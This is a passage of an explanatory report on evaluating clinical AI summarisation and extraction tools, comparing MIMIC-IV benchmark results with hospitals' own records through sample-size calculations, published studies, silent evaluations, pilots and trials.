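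Hospitals often keep research copies of their records with names and dates removed, and a test on such a copy can miss some of the same problems as a test on MIMIC-IV. A hospital with access to both the original and the redacted copy of each summary can run the tool on both to measure how much redaction alone changes the score.

The number of summaries the hospital needs depends on the size of the fall it wants to detect. Statisticians usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of noticing a real fall (the power). These choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the formula. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% by comparing two equal groups, one from MIMIC-IV and one from the hospital, each group needs

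```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)²
  = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01
  = 196
```

If the team treats the 90% as a fixed target, only the local score is uncertain, and the hospital needs fewer cases:

```
n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)²
  = (0.588 + 0.336)² / 0.01
  ≈ 86
```

With 86 summaries, the hospital would conclude that accuracy had fallen if the tool got about 71 or fewer right. A MIMIC-IV score is an estimate, but if it is based on a thousand summaries, allowing for its uncertainty takes only about a dozen more local summaries. Smaller falls in accuracy are much harder to detect.

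| True local accuracy, against 90% on MIMIC-IV | Cases in each of two groups | Local cases if 90% is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 683 | 316 |
| 80% | 196 | 86 |
| 70% | 59 | 24 |

A sample of 86 can show that accuracy fell but gives only a rough estimate of how much. If the tool gets 69 right, the 95% confidence interval for its local accuracy runs from about 71% to 87%. Each case also has to be a whole summary, even if it lists ten medicines, because a tool that misreads an unfamiliar table of medicines may get all ten wrong.

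If two clinicians each spend ten minutes on every summary, reading 86 summaries takes only about 29 hours of their combined time. A team may wait months for permission, so once a hospital has granted access, the team might as well review 200 or 300.

### What tests on hospitals' own notes have found

Williams, Subramanian and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco compared hospital courses written by GPT-4 Turbo with those written by the patients' doctors in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025). They gave the model all the earlier notes from each of 100 randomly chosen stays between 2019 and 2022. Twenty-two physicians rated both versions against the notes without knowing which one the model had written.

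| Average per text | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Statements without support in the notes | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Overall potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The reviewers rated the two kinds of text about equally for quality (3.67 out of 5 for the model and 3.77 for the doctors) and had no clear preference. The model's individual errors were no more dangerous than the doctors', but it made more of them. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, so the error counts are weak evidence about current tools.

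The study also tested the automatic measures that many MIMIC-IV benchmarks rely on. ROUGE, BLEU and similar scores correlated only weakly with the reviewers' ratings. One measure of semantic similarity was high even when the researchers compared the model's text with a doctor's text about a different patient. A hospital that repeats a MIMIC-IV summarisation test locally should therefore have clinicians read the output, even if the original benchmark used only automatic scores.

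The 100 stays were relatively easy cases. The researchers included only patients who were on one service, stayed three to six days and left the hospital alive. They also excluded stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes, because the model they first planned to use could read only 32,000. Of the hospital's 145,501 stays, 6,189 (about 4%) qualified. These criteria left out the longest and most complicated charts, where a tool is most likely to miss something.

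In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues used 52 stays at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. Four junior doctors chose the cases from patients they had treated and helped write the instructions for GPT-4. The study used 43 cases for development and kept nine for the final test. For each draft, a doctor said whether they would be willing to sign it.

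The doctors would have signed eight of the nine, some with minor changes. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%, and Carenzo and colleagues ask for a larger study. In the development rounds, doctors refused 20 of 43 drafts in the first and 7 of 39 in the second, but these results are harder to interpret because the researchers added the answer "yes, with minor changes" between the rounds.

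The London team also ran into problems that 1,500-word summaries would probably not have revealed. Some patients' notes exceeded GPT-4's limit of 128,000 tokens, so the researchers first split them into pieces and had the model remove the repetition. The service's default safety filter also blocked some prompts because it classified their language as violent, and the hospital had to change the settings.

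In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small and colleagues tested how much work a draft leaves for the doctor. For 100 general medicine admissions, resident doctors edited both the AI's hospital courses and the original doctors' until they met a quality standard. The residents changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the doctors'.

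Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* that the residents did not know the patients and had ten minutes to review each patient's record and three minutes to edit. The residents may therefore have missed subtle errors. The AI's texts contained more invented statements than the doctors' did, and some remained after editing.

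The AI's texts were more complete than the doctors' in Small and colleagues' test but less complete at UCSF. The tools, patients and instructions all differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a hospital can't use either one to predict its own.

### Silent evaluation

In a silent evaluation, the team's tool would run each time a doctor signed a discharge summary, but the treating clinicians would not see its output. Reviewers would compare its lists with the chart a few days later. The evaluation would include real names and dates, summaries that a doctor corrects the next morning, and EHR requests that time out or return half a note.

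*The silent trial*, by Kwong and colleagues, shows what this step can catch. It describes a program that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The program's AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. The patients' ages and the proportion of left and right kidneys had shifted, and the hospital had changed its image format. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. No test on a fixed dataset would have revealed the format change, which had nothing to do with medicine.

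Hospitals have no agreed way to check a result against live records. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al.) found 75 silent evaluations among 891 articles from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the output against what was true of the patient on the ward, and those that did varied widely in thoroughness. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that the international project CANAIRI is drafting guidance and that its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory.

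Running the tool silently on live records takes mainly technical work. Hospital staff have to connect it to the EHR, keep it running and store its output securely, and clinicians still have to read that output. The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if the tool is right and the doctor is wrong. If it lists a penicillin allergy for a patient going home on amoxicillin, somebody has to see that in time and be allowed to act on it.

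### Supervised pilots

In a supervised pilot, a small group of clinicians uses the tool in patient care and checks everything it writes. Stanford ran one for ten weeks, from August to October 2025, on a single inpatient unit. The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* on 8 May 2026 (Stanford, 2026).

The tool, MedAgentBrief, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every night it drafted a hospital course for each patient from the admission note and the daily progress notes, checked the draft against the notes and added citations. It sent the drafts by secure email to 11 attending physicians, who could use or ignore them (TechTarget, *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*). The system wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and the physicians used AI text in 219 of those discharges (57%).

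The physicians commented on 100 drafts. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented statements in two. The omissions were typically plans for stable long-term conditions, or the doctors' remaining uncertainty about a diagnosis. The physicians judged that 88 drafts had no potential for harm even unedited, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. Two investigators reviewed that draft and concluded that it posed no risk.

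These figures probably make the tool look better than it is, because physicians mostly rated the drafts they liked. They commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't. A pilot could avoid this by having a reviewer rate a random sample of all the drafts, including those that physicians didn't use.

The physicians' impressions also differed from the logs. Nearly a third estimated that the tool saved them more than 15 minutes per summary. According to the EHR's logs, the median time physicians spent in a summary fell from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The logs may not count time spent reading the chart, but a saving of more than 15 minutes still seems unlikely.

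Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, though scores rose for two of the ten physicians who answered both surveys. The pilot had no comparison group, so the fall could also have come from a quieter season or from the attention the physicians received.

Pilots elsewhere are of similar size. In one pilot at a Dutch academic hospital, 21 resident doctors and four physician assistants drafted 379 summaries with a tool inside the EHR (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026, *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*).

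Results for one task may not carry over to another, even with the same tool in the same hospital. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* describes a tool that drafts emergency discharge summaries and assessments of patients before an anaesthetic. Its average safety rating was 4.73 for the summaries and 3.88 for the assessments. In 33 of 200 ratings of the assessments (16.5%), the rater saw a bad effect on the doctor's decision.

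### Rare harms

A pilot without a serious incident is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. When reviewers find no harm in *n* cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. No harm in 300 cases is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, because at that rate the chance of 300 harm-free cases in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The Stanford physicians reported no severe harm in 100 drafts, so the rate among drafts like those could be up to about 3%. At a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year, a 1% rate would affect 200 patients a year. If reviewers found one harm in 300 cases, the upper limit would be about 1.6%.

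To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one case in a thousand, reviewers need about 3,000 cases without that harm. If two readers each spend ten minutes on a case, the review takes 1,000 hours of clinical work. Few pilots have that much reviewer time, so hospitals have to keep looking for rare errors after they adopt a tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire these tools in routine practice.

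MIMIC-IV has enough discharge summaries to search for rare errors in how a tool reads them. If the team's tool invents a medicine in one summary in 2,000, the team could find that error by running the tool on 20,000 MIMIC-IV summaries and using a program to flag any drug name in the output that isn't in the summary. This test could not find errors that arise only from live data.

### Controlled trials

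A controlled trial randomly assigns patients or doctors to groups with or without the tool, so a quiet season affects both groups equally. Pavol Jozef Safarik University's *The Accuracy and Efficacy of Large Language Model Written Hospital Course Summaries* is the registry entry for a Slovak trial called CLEAN, which had not started enrolling as of June 2026. For half the discharges, a model on the hospital's own computers will draft the hospital course from the complete notes and the doctor will edit it, while for the other half doctors will write it as usual. Judges who don't know how each text was written will decide whether it has all the important information and nothing false.

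CLEAN needs 786 discharges because it tests whether the AI-assisted texts are no more than five percentage points worse. A small study can miss a drop just because it has too few discharges, so finding no drop would not be enough to show this. One weakness is that the same doctors may write in both groups, and those who get used to the AI's drafts may start to write differently without them.

Because trials are expensive, *AI as an intervention* recommends first using a silent evaluation to measure something close to the outcome that matters. The team could count the wrong medicine lists that would have reached a family doctor, which is much quicker than counting readmissions.

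Most AI products reach hospitals without a trial. HealthDay (2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, researchers could link 2.5% to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Most of these devices read images or signals. Many tools that draft or summarise notes don't need the agency's authorisation, so they may have been tested even less.

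### The same systems on MIMIC-IV and on a hospital's records

The best way to learn how far a MIMIC-IV score carries over to a hospital's own records is to run the same tool on both. Published comparisons of this kind seem scarce for tools that read notes, although they are common for models that predict outcomes from measurements. Mukherjee and colleagues had notes from both MIMIC-IV and the NIH hospital but pooled them for their ranking.

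Chen and colleagues, who replayed admissions day by day, come closer to checking a MIMIC-IV result against live records. They used 96 cardiology admissions from MIMIC-IV and 96, with a similar mix of diagnoses, from a teaching hospital in China. Seven AI systems ran on the Chinese records, but only four ran on MIMIC-IV, because the researchers kept its text on their own servers to follow PhysioNet's terms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate system on the Chinese records, has no MIMIC-IV score.

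Among cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% of the Chinese cases and 76.2% of the MIMIC-IV cases included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Part of that 21-point gap exists because the two sets of cases were tested with different sets of systems. For the three single models that ran on both, the Chinese figure was 63.6%, which narrows the gap to about 13 points. The remaining difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the MIMIC-IV figure runs from 59.5% to 87.5%.

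The same three models changed places on final diagnoses, as an AI judge scored them.

| Model | Acceptable diagnosis, Chinese hospital | Acceptable diagnosis, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.4% | 34.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.0% | 40.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

A hospital that chose the top model on MIMIC-IV would have bought the one that did worst on the Chinese records. The MIMIC-IV order is uncertain, because only 14 cases separate first from last, but the Chinese order is fairly clear. The orders differ partly because 79 of the 96 Chinese admission notes included a diagnosis from the referring clinic. The doctors had this diagnosis on arrival too, so it wasn't hindsight, but it made the task easier. The languages also differed, and MIMIC-IV patients had longer stays with more decisions, which left more room for error.

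The benefit of specific feedback did carry over. When the researchers told a system what was wrong with a decision and why, it fixed the error at the next step in 74% of the Chinese cases and 79% of the MIMIC-IV ones, compared with 26% and 16% when they only told it to reconsider. A comparison between two ways of using a system may therefore transfer between hospitals better than the system's accuracy does, though this is one study with 50 errors from each source.

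A cleaner comparison would use the same version of the tool, the same sections of each summary and the same reviewers for both sets. The five-person team could do this with 200 summaries from each source, which is enough to detect a ten-point fall.

### What a report on a MIMIC-IV test should state

A score is easier to check at a hospital if its publishers say exactly how they got it. Researchers already have a general guideline for reporting studies of language models in medicine, TRIPOD-LLM. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, add that the evidence should match what the tool is allowed to do. They put extracting a medicine list from a discharge note one level below recommending a test, which needs different evidence. For a test on MIMIC-IV, a report should state:

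- the versions of MIMIC-IV, MIMIC-IV-Note, the tool and its underlying model, and the date of the test;
- the cohort, including how many admissions each exclusion removed and, through PhysioNet, the hadm_ids of the rest;
- which sections of the summary the tool could see, and whether the answer appeared in any of them;
- a score on arrival-time information, if the tool will run before doctors know the diagnosis;
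- where the reference answers came from (billing codes, the summary's own text, clinicians or an AI judge) and how often two clinicians agreed on them;
- how the researchers ran the model, whether on their own computers or through a service with zero data retention, and which systems they had to leave out for that reason;
- the claim the test supports, such as "lists every current medicine correctly in 90% of summaries from one Boston hospital, 2008 to 2019".
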